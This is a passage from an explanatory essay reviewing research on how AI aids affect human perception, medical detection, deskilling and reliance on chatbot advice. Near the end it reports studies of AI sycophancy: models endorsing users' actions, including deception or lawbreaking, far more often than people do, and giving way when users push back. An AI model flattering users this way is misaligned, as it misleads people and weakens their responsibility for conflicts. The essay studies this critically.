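When participants called more arrays sad, the faces may have looked sadder to them, or they may have become more willing to answer "sad" about faces that looked the same as before. *Signal detection theory* provides two measures that help separate these possibilities. It assumes that the same array can look sadder to a person on one occasion than on another, and that she answers "sad" whenever her impression of sadness is strong enough. The *criterion* (*c*) is how strong that impression has to be, and *sensitivity* (*d′*) is how well her impressions distinguish sad arrays from happy ones.

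Researchers calculate both from two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of sad arrays that she calls sad, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of happy arrays that she wrongly calls sad:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *z* turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, a higher one becomes positive and a lower one negative. A negative *c* means she is biased towards answering "sad".

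The following illustrative figures produce about the same change as the faces experiment:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| False alarms | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| All arrays called sad | 50% | 61% |
| Answers that are right | 70% | 69% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0 | −0.32 |

This person recognises more of the sad arrays but also mistakes more of the happy ones for sad. She tells them apart as well as before and her accuracy hardly changes, so a test of accuracy alone would miss the influence.

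A change in the criterion can reflect a change in how she sees the faces, not just in how she answers. Suppose that every face now looks a little sadder to her. Her impressions of sad and happy arrays would strengthen by the same amount, more of both would be strong enough for the answer "sad", and the formulas would again give the same *d′* and a lower *c*. In the same way, a teacher's pass rate can go up because she has lowered the pass mark or because she has started giving everyone five extra marks. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* (2018) makes this point about shifted judgements in general. The theory can locate the criterion only relative to a person's impressions, so the answers alone can't show which moved. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination* (2025) also notes that changes in how the senses encode a stimulus can shift the criterion.

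Another approach is to ask people to reproduce what they saw. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (2023) compares three ways of biasing a judgement: making one answer correct more often, paying more for one answer, and using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. All three changed people's decisions, but only the illusion changed their reproductions. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025) used the same three biases on lines that people classified as short or long. Rewards had the largest effect on the classifications and the illusion the smallest, so a large shift in people's answers isn't a sign that anything looks different to them.

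In the faces experiment, people who saw a trusted network answer "more sad" 65% of the time may have come to believe that most arrays were sad, and may have given that answer whenever they were unsure. That would explain the result without any change in how the faces looked to them. In the dots experiment, people gave a number rather than one of two answers, but they could still have learned to add a few points to it.

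A better test would have people adjust a single face until it matched the average of an array, both before and after they worked with the biased network. Even that might not be decisive, because decision biases can affect such measures too, as *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026) warns. Its later experiments removed feedback on the reproductions and varied which way people had to turn the mouse wheel, to keep response habits from affecting the results.

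### Advice that moves the boundary

Two studies of advice measured sensitivity separately from the criterion, the boundary between answers. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. This is a word puzzle, not a perceptual task, but the advice came from a real language model, GPT-4, whose stored answers were right 70% of the time. People who saw a plain recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower than people who had no help, so they needed less evidence to accept a theme. Adding an explanation to the recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.34. Sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation had roughly the same criterion as those without help.

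More knowledgeable participants had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no different, so knowledge didn't seem to protect them. Because the recommendations came with the puzzles, the study can't show what people would have done after the advice was removed. The figure for explanations also reflects more than reliance, because explanations give people reasons.

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, did test people without the adviser. Participants classified patterns of dots as radial, like the spokes of a wheel, or concentric, like ripples. Most patterns were spirals between the two, with angles from 0° to 90°, and people naturally put the boundary near 45°. During about an hour and a half of training, participants saw a partner's answer after each judgement. They believed the partner was in the next room,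 but a computer program produced the answers. For 21 of the participants, the program put the boundary at 60°.

When these 21 people worked alone again, their average boundary had moved from 46.5° to 56.2°, while their sensitivity hadn't changed. People who trained alone didn't shift significantly, and neither did people whose simulated partner used 45°. Seventeen of the 21 came back six weeks later, and their average boundary was still at 55.8°. This shift lasted much longer than any in the experiments with AI, although the partner was presented as human. Even people who had practised for days with corrections after every answer moved by about 5.6° when the partner's boundary differed from theirs. Human company seems to have mattered, because the shift was only half as large when people trained alone with answers from an absent adviser. An AI aid is probably more like the absent adviser.

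Zhan and colleagues argue that the patterns really did look different. They used a *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers evidence until she has enough for one answer. Advice can give one answer a head start, which the researchers treat as a bias in responding, or it can make evidence build up faster towards that answer, which they treat as a change in perception. In the group whose partner used 60°, the effect on how fast evidence built up was clearly larger than the head start, but this wasn't clear in the group with the unbiased partner.

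The model doesn't settle the matter. Its estimates come from the later tests and also from answers people gave just after seeing the partner's choice. No fact determines where "radial" stops and "concentric" starts in a spiral, either, so people may have learned a convention. Someone whose colleagues all call a certain shade of teal "green" may call it green for years without hesitating, but it needn't look any greener to her. The six weeks do rule out the possibility that people were only being polite to their partner.

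### Bias that outlasts the AI, and what warnings do to it

No one seems to have directly replicated the faces and dots experiments yet. The closest later work uses another visual task, which Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute developed before Glickman and Sharot's paper appeared. In their *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), students looked at invented tissue samples made of dark and light cells. For half of the students, a sample with more dark cells than light was positive for an invented disease, and for the other half the rule was reversed. The samples ranged from 80% dark to 20% dark. A fictitious AI gave the right answer for 50 of the 60 samples but was wrong about all ten that were 40% dark.

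In the first experiment, students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it. Individual results varied widely, so a minority of students probably followed the AI most of the time while many others ignored its mistakes. Students who made more of the AI's errors also rated it as more accurate, though they gave this rating afterwards. The next experiment had 199 people. Half had the AI's help for 60 samples, and then everyone classified 25 on their own. Those who had worked with the AI repeated its errors.

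These errors look like another moved boundary. For students who had to call mostly dark samples positive, an AI that accepts 40% dark and rejects 30% behaves as if the boundary were at about 35% instead of 50%. But here the students had an explicit rule, so moving the boundary was a mistake, not just a different convention. They could have made this mistake because 40% dark had come to look like a majority, or because they recognised a kind of sample the AI had called positive and stopped comparing the colours.

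*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the same task to test whether warnings help. In one experiment, some of the 175 students read that the AI was right 80% of the time and others that it was wrong 20% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but students who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the bias. In a second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and have biases also reduced the bias people acquired.

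Warnings made no difference to people who wrote with an opinionated assistant, so reliance is a more likely explanation for AI's influence on perceptual judgement than for its influence on those writers.

The warning protected people only partly. In the third experiment, everyone in one group read the warning and then classified the samples with the AI's help, while another group worked without the AI from the start. The warned group still made more errors than the unaided group.

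## Detection with an AI aid and after it is removed

Some doctors make perceptual judgements for a living. Radiologists look for tumours on scans, and during a colonoscopy, endoscopists use a camera to search the bowel for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. Many now work with software that suggests a rating for a scan or draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. Studies have measured how such an aid affects detection while it is on, and a few have also measured how well doctors detect things after it is removed.

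### Following a wrong suggestion

*Automation bias* means following an automated aid's output instead of checking carefully, including when the output is wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors who use decision-support software.

According to the review, the clearest estimate of the effect's size comes from an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

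| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Implied share of suggestions adopted | Implied accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

The last two columns are rough estimates calculated from the first two. The calculation assumes that a radiologist either adopts a suggestion or judges for herself, and that her own judgement is equally good whether the suggestion is right or wrong. Under these assumptions, the gap between the first two columns equals the share of suggestions she adopts.

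On these assumptions, even the very experienced radiologists adopted more than a third of the suggestions. The inexperienced ones adopted the most, but they also had the most to gain. With seven in ten suggestions right, they would have got about 62% of their ratings right, compared with 49% without the aid. The very experienced would have got about 71% right, no better than their 72% without it. So following many wrong suggestions doesn't by itself show that someone relies on an aid too much.

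The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the readers a reason to trust the next one. They were not told that the system's accuracy then fell to 70%. Ana was in the same position when her assistant got worse at answering questions about shops in Mill Street.

False alarms had a similar effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Some marks pointed to harmless features, such as an artery that splits and rejoins. Inexperienced readers rated these scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With only nine readers in three groups, the last result may reflect a few steady individuals more than the effect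 of experience.

Researchers also tend to show readers far more disease than they would see at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has it. A reader who expects cancer in half the images has more reason to believe that a marked area is cancer.

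It is also hard to tell which errors the aid caused. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. But some trainees would have made the same mistake without the suggestion, and the counterfactual test requires subtracting those errors.

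When an AI aid changes someone's answer, it may be because it pointed them to evidence they could then see for themselves, not because they deferred to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their ratings after seeing an AI's output. Some said it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, others that they trusted it more than their own first judgement, and neither reason was clearly more common. When trainees changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI.

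### Missing what the aid did not mark

An aid can also lead a doctor to miss things even when all its marks are correct. If she assumes an unmarked area is clear, she may search it less carefully.

There is some evidence that people search less when they use an AI aid. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used a polyp-detection aid. This may be harmless, since someone whose eyes go straight to a polyp the aid has boxed doesn't need to search for it, but it becomes a problem if she also stops searching for polyps the aid hasn't boxed.

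*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) mentions another experiment, by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people reading mammograms detected significantly less when they expected support from the software. If expecting help is enough to make people search less, an aid can affect what they see before it has marked anything.

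Reduced search is compatible with better detection overall. Suppose that a radiologist working alone finds 80 of every 100 lesions. Her new aid marks 70 of the 100, all correctly, and she accepts every mark. If she searched the rest of each image as carefully as before, she would find 24 of the 30 unmarked lesions (80%), for a total of 94. If she searches less carefully and finds only half of them, her total is 85. She now finds five more lesions than she did alone, but also misses nine that she would have found with her old care. (These numbers are illustrative.)

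The radiologist's case is close to Ana's. Every mark is correct, and nobody wants the radiologist to miss anything, but she assumes the marks are more complete than they are. It would be a reliance-only case on the narrow reading of the first condition, as long as the manufacturer hadn't suggested that the aid finds everything. Real aids also make false marks, so studies of them don't isolate the effect of this assumption.

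### When detection goes up

The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* also finds consistent gains, particularly for very small polyps, but adds that nobody yet knows whether these extra finds reduce deaths from bowel cancer. It also reports that doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, whose removal may bring patients cost and anxiety without preventing cancer.

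The gains don't always appear in everyday practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a randomised trial under ordinary clinical conditions in which the same class of AI did not improve detection. Pedersen and colleagues found that the benefit depended on experience. They followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across. With AI, this rose from 31.9% to 39.5% of colonoscopies among the seven who had done fewer than 1,000 before the study. Among the six with more experience, it went from 28.3% to 26.7%, not a significant change.

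Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced endoscopists may be less enthusiastic about the software and use it less. Some participants found its sound signal especially disturbing. If so, the experienced group avoided the aid's influence partly by not relying on it, and would have avoided its mistakes in the same way.

### Colonoscopies without the aid

Budzyń and colleagues examined whether introducing AI changes how well endoscopists work without it. Four Polish clinics began using an AI aid at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the aid switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the aid was introduced with those from the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists did both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

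The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The effect of AI is hard to isolate because other things changed too. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which left the clinics with more room for patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in unrecorded ways. The endoscopists may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

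A comparison group of similar clinics without AI would help. If those clinics had kept their detection rate over the same months, the screening suspension would be much less likely to explain the drop. In the second period, the clinics assigned colonoscopies to AI or no AI by date, which allows a fair comparison of the two. But every endoscopist in that comparison had already been exposed to AI, so it can't show how exposure affected them.

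The AI-assisted colonoscopies make the result harder to interpret. Their detection rate was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without AI but lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced, although this last difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues propose that exposure to AI lowered doctors' unaided performance, and that trials may overstate AI's benefit by comparing AI-assisted performance with unaided performance that AI has already worsened. But something unrelated to AI, such as a different mix of patients, could have lowered both rates.

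*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises the published objections, which include differences between the two patient groups, missing inspection times and the small number of endoscopists. Budzyń and colleagues had partly anticipated the first objection. The later group included more men and more people under sedation, which should have raised the detection rate, but its patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it.

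Another objection is that two secondary measures didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weaker to me than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, narrowly missing significance. That drop of about 20% is close to the 21% drop in the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas found didn't change, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a drop of nearly half.

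The small number of endoscopists is more worrying. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. By my calculation, the women's colonoscopies account for about two-thirds of the overall drop. The aid may have affected the women more, but they may also have had an unusually good three months before it arrived and then returned to their normal level. Budzyń and colleagues raise this second possibility, *regression to the mean*, about the clinics that started with the highest rates.

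### Does the effect last?

In the final phase of Pedersen and colleagues' study, the endoscopists no longer used AI. The inexperienced group found polyps of at least 5 mm in 36.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 31.9% before they had used AI. This increase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced group's rate was 27.2%, compared with 28.3% at the start, with three of the six endoscopists getting worse and the rest improving.

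These results don't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced group, the confidence interval runs from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. A fall of five percentage points would fit the Norwegian data and lie well within the range that Budzyń and colleagues reported. The inexperienced group's last phase came on average 17 months after its first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

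Another difference between the studies is that the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using the aid, whereas the Polish ones still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear after an aid is removed. That would make sense if the Polish endoscopists still recognised adenomas as well as before but had got into the habit of waiting for the aid to mark them with a box. This habit could fade within weeks of working without the aid.

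Some longer-term results are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced, and the endoscopists who were already good at detection improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for people to improve for other reasons.

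An aid might even help people learn the skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI went on to do better colonoscopies. The study included only six endoscopists, so a single talented trainee could have accounted for much of the difference.

### Losing help partway through a task

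Researchers can give and withdraw help at random much more easily online than in a hospital. The online experiments that do this test reasoning, not perception, so they can't settle the dispute about colonoscopy, but they show how quickly help can affect unaided work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 for most of the problems. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did the last three unaided.

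| Experiment | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test they took before the chatbot appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer significant in that experiment, though it was in the reading experiment.

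In the fractions experiments, the researchers had given the chatbot the correct solutions in advance, so people weren't learning mistakes from it, as they had from the biased algorithms in the perceptual experiments. The chatbot left people worse off mainly because they did less of the work themselves. Someone who copies 12 answers gets 12 fewer chances to practise than someone who works them out, so the gap may reflect practice that the AI group missed more than skill that it lost. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and more effortful. Their participants were paid the same regardless of what they solved, so they had little reason to keep trying.

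How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for the control group. The few who had the chatbot but never used it solved 89%. Ignoring a chatbot should hardly give people better practice than not having one, so this group was probably more able or more determined to begin with. Such differences may also skew the other comparisons between types of user.

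*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people asked a simulated AI for more help with logic puzzles when asking cost less, and that those who asked did worse once the AI was removed. Here too, people who needed help may have been weaker from the start. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) concludes that later unaided performance depends on whether the AI replaces someone's thinking or supports it. It notes that earlier systems that withheld direct answers prevented losses but left people no better off than they would have been without AI.

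None of the three experiments by Liu and colleagues retested people later. The session took about 15 minutes and the unaided problems followed immediately, so the participants may have recovered within hours.

A larger study, which surveyed 1,923 adults on how using generative AI affects their confidence in their own thinking, can't be used as evidence because the journal retracted it in September 2026, after its only author, Sarah Baldeo, refused to share the data with the editors (Retraction Watch, *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*, 2026). Retraction Watch had earlier described doubts about the paper, including a chart whose bars didn't match their labels. There is other evidence that AI distorts people's view of their own performance. In a study described in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025), people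 using AI scored higher on logic tests than people working alone but overestimated how well they had done. That finding is about self-assessment while the AI is available, and doesn't show that anyone had become worse at logic.

### When checking becomes harder

If unaided skill does fall, an aid can gain influence over someone without changing. Suppose an aid is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 scans and a radiologist catches 50 of these errors. As far as she can tell, it is right 95% of the time. If her skill declines and she catches only 30, it will seem right 97% of the time. The aid will seem to her to have improved, which gives her what seems to be a good reason to check it less.

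If she instead notices that she is getting worse, the weighting model implies that she should rely on the aid more. If the variance of her errors doubles, from 1.5 times the aid's to 3 times, the best weight to give the aid rises from 0.6 to 0.75. She then takes on more of the aid's errors, even though she is responding sensibly to her own decline.

As her unaided detection declines, she also loses more by giving up the aid. If she finds 85 of 100 lesions with it and 80 without it, she finds five fewer when she switches it off. If her unaided total falls to 70 while her aided total stays at 85, she finds 15 fewer. That loss may give whoever supplies the aid some power over her.

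There is little direct evidence that people go through this whole sequence. The closest is *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed participants in three waves. The share who regarded AI as a normal tool for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. By the last wave, confidence in checking an AI's answers to complex problems was 59.1%, compared with 63.6% for solving such problems alone. The paper treats falling confidence in checking as a sign of lost skill, but people may also lose confidence because they have learned how hard AI's mistakes are to spot.

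Ana's case wouldn't require her to lose any perceptual skill. Before she had the assistant, she might have skimmed the council's minutes in half an hour, because she knew which committee dealt with the buses and which councillors to ignore. After a year of not reading them, she could need a whole evening, while the assistant still answers in a few seconds.

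## Reliance, argument and flattery in chatbot advice

Software that draws a box around a polyp gives no reasons for its choice, but a chatbot can explain its answer, argue for it and flatter the user. Someone who changes her mind after talking to a chatbot may have relied on its answer, found its argument convincing, enjoyed having it agree with her, or some combination of these. Most chatbot experiments allow at least two of these influences at once.

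### How to tell them apart

An ideal experiment would give everyone the same answer and vary three things around it: whether reasons come with it, whether the chatbot sides with the person, and whether the person trusts the source. That makes eight groups. Leaving agreement aside for now, suppose the other four groups moved towards the answer by these amounts on a 100-point scale (the numbers are invented):

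| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 12 | 2 |
| Answer with reasons | 18 | 8 |

Trust adds 10 points in both rows, and reasons add 6 in both columns. So when people get reasons from a source they trust, 10 of the 18 points are due to reliance, 6 to the reasons, and 2 to merely seeing the answer.

Now suppose that reasons from a distrusted source move people by 3 points instead of 8. Reasons then add 6 points when people trust the source but only 1 when they don't, so 5 of the 18 points appear only when trust and reasons are both present. Crediting those 5 to either reliance or argument would be arbitrary. Real effects may often work like this, because most arguments rest on claims that the listener can't check. If the assistant argues for more police patrols by citing a trial in another town, Ana can follow the reasoning, but she has to trust the assistant's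 account of the trial.

Agreement is harder to vary because it depends on what Ana already thinks, so researchers can't add it to an answer and keep everything else the same. They can compare people who started with different views, but those people may differ in other ways too. Or they can randomly assign the chatbot to agree or disagree with each person, but then the content of its answer changes along with the agreement.

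### Following wrong answers

The most direct evidence of reliance comes from experiments in which people could consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They ran three experiments with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

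In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven such problems in a laboratory. Two-thirds of them could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation. People with access opened the chat for slightly more than half the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

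The 80% partly reflects the problems themselves, because many people would have given the tempting answer without any help. The accuracy figures, which include problems for which people left the chat closed, allow a better estimate:

| | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Having access to a chatbot that gave the wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 14 points. People opened the chat in 53% of cases. If the chatbot had no effect when they left it closed, about 27 answers in every 100 consultations went from right to wrong. Accuracy was about 40 points lower with this chatbot than with one that gave the right answer, a difference of roughly 74 answers in every 100 consultations.

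The two estimates differ because they use different baselines, as in the case of Ana and the local paper. Many people would have made the same mistake without the chatbot, so removing it would have prevented only some of the mistakes, while changing its answer would have prevented many more.

Both estimates combine reliance with argument, since every answer came with an explanation. The second experiment offers limited evidence about how much the explanations mattered. Some of its 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem, which left little time to open the chat, read the explanation and think about it. They followed 72% of the wrong answers they asked for, compared with 75% for people without a time limit. If careful reading of the explanations were the main reason people followed wrong answers, the time limit should have lowered that rate more. The evidence is limited because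 a short explanation takes only a few seconds to read, and a bad one may work best on someone in a hurry.

In the third experiment, some people earned money for correct answers and were told after each problem whether they had been right. They followed 58% of the wrong answers they requested from the chatbot, compared with 80% among people who got neither money nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92% compared with 88%. If they had simply trusted the chatbot less, they would have followed fewer right answers too, so at least some of them must have judged the answers one by one. Because the same people got both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which helped.

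People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's mistakes. In the first experiment, someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Reliance would produce this pattern, but Shaw and Nave asked about trust only after the problems, when people had already formed an opinion of this chatbot.

The term "surrender" is also stronger than the results support. The experiments recorded whether people's answers matched the chatbot's, so someone who thought hard about a bad explanation and accepted it would be recorded the same way as someone who didn't think at all. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the researchers' view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The experiments, which gave people seven trick questions with a chat window beside them, can't establish that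 either, but they do show that people often adopt wrong answers they could have rejected.

### Answers about turtles

A set of experiments with much less argument in them comes from Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Their 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. (Newer models were often right about most of them, so the error rate says little about chatbots in general.)

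In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In a repeat that used recorded answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments that didn't pay people for accuracy, people with the chatbot gave the right answer 9% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it. So the chatbot led people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined, and it also displaced right answers they would have given on their own.

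These experiments come closer to isolating reliance than those of Shaw and Nave. No colour is a tempting wrong answer for a cartoon turtle the way 10 cents is for the price of the ball. The researchers told the model to answer briefly, so it had little room to argue for its answers. People asked about the turtle without first giving an opinion, so the chatbot could not flatter them by agreeing.

Confidence ratings suggest that people believed the chatbot's answers and were not just typing them in because a guess carried no penalty. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who were not paid for accuracy rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without the chatbot and 76 with it. Some of the low ratings without the chatbot must have come from people who had just declined to answer, but even if they all rated their confidence at zero, the others would have averaged only about 36. People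 who were only guessing had no reason to be so confident in the chatbot's answers.

In the later experiments, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. In the first experiment that reminded people of the rule before every question, those with the chatbot got 16% right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of 6 cents a question, while people without the chatbot lost about half a cent. Payment made people consult the chatbot less often and decline a little more, but they still declined far less than people without it.

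In the last experiment, the answers appeared automatically. Without payment, people who saw them declined only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who saw no answers. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people asking a chatbot for answers, which might have made them feel committed to using them.

The experiments lack a source that people distrust. Marcoccia and colleagues leave three explanations open: people may trust the AI, they may find it easier to commit to an answer when one is already there, or a fluent answer may make them less aware that they don't know. Only the first is clearly reliance. An extra group that saw the same answers, with a truthful note that nearly all of them were wrong, would help separate trust from the other two explanations.

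### What an argument adds

At the other extreme, researchers set up a chatbot to change people's minds. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work by Costello, Salvi, Hackenburg and others as evidence that language models are exceptionally persuasive, and further work in which the models were persuasive even with misinformation. These experiments don't test reliance alone, even if the chatbot's claims are accurate, because the chatbot is meant to move people toward a particular view.

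A strong result in one of these experiments still wouldn't show how much the chatbot's reasoning contributed. If a chatbot changes more minds about police patrols than a skilled human debater, it might have better arguments. It might also cite more studies in the same time, or people might be readier to believe the studies it cites. In the last two cases, the audience is relying on the chatbot for facts while it argues.

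The experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues with consistently right and wrong assistants are more useful here because they varied both the assistant's record and the amount of argument. A good record didn't help full conversations significantly more than one-line answers. This looks more like the first version of the invented table, in which trust adds about as much with reasons as without them. But there may still be a difference that the experiments didn't detect, and right answers usually have better arguments, so the effect of a good record is hard to separate from that of good reasoning.

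Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an answer but no better at judging whether it is correct, as seems to have happened with Benk and Miller's word puzzles. If the explanations had worked by giving people good reasons, people's judgement should have improved. People seem instead to have treated them more as a sign that the source was competent. If so, some of what looks like the effect of argument is really reliance.

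### When the chatbot takes your side

Suppose Ana cuts back her neighbour's hedge without permission, they have a row, and she asks an AI assistant whether she was wrong. A friend might have told her to apologise. If the assistant tells her she was only keeping the path clear, she may not apologise, although her opinion of what she did hasn't changed. A study that looked only for changes of opinion would find no influence, even though the assistant made a difference compared with talking to the friend.

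Excessive agreement of this kind is called *sycophancy*. Cheng and colleagues studied it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science in 2026. According to Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. This figure is relative, so if people endorsed 40 actions in 100, the models would have endorsed about 60.

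Hopkins and colleagues report that agreeable responses made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. People also preferred these responses, trusted them more and became more inclined to depend on the AI. Ana may be reluctant to apologise because she takes the assistant's verdict as evidence that she did nothing wrong, which is reliance. Or the reassurance may just make her feel better about herself, as it might even from a doting aunt whose opinion she wouldn't treat as evidence.

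Because flattery increases trust, its effects are harder to separate from those of reliance. If an assistant agrees with Ana about the hedge, its next answer may influence her more, even if that answer contains no flattery. Researchers who studied only the later answer would attribute the whole effect to reliance. They would be right in one sense, but flattery would have produced some of that reliance. They could check for this by following people over several conversations and varying the assistant's agreement only in the first.

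A chatbot that gives way to a user isn't always flattering her. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested what models do when a user pushes back on their answers to puzzles. They gave way in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve reliably and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't. The paper classes the second kind as deference, since a model without an answer of its own has little to give up. When two of the models used as much reasoning as possible, neither adopted an answer the user pushed in any of nearly 1,200 conversations.

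More reasoning helped reliably only when the answer could be verified, and its effect on matters of opinion varied. Whether Ana was wrong about the hedge can't be verified in this way, and the assistant has only her account. If it gives way when she protests, she may take this as independent support for her view, even though its response is based only on what she said.

### What happens in real conversations

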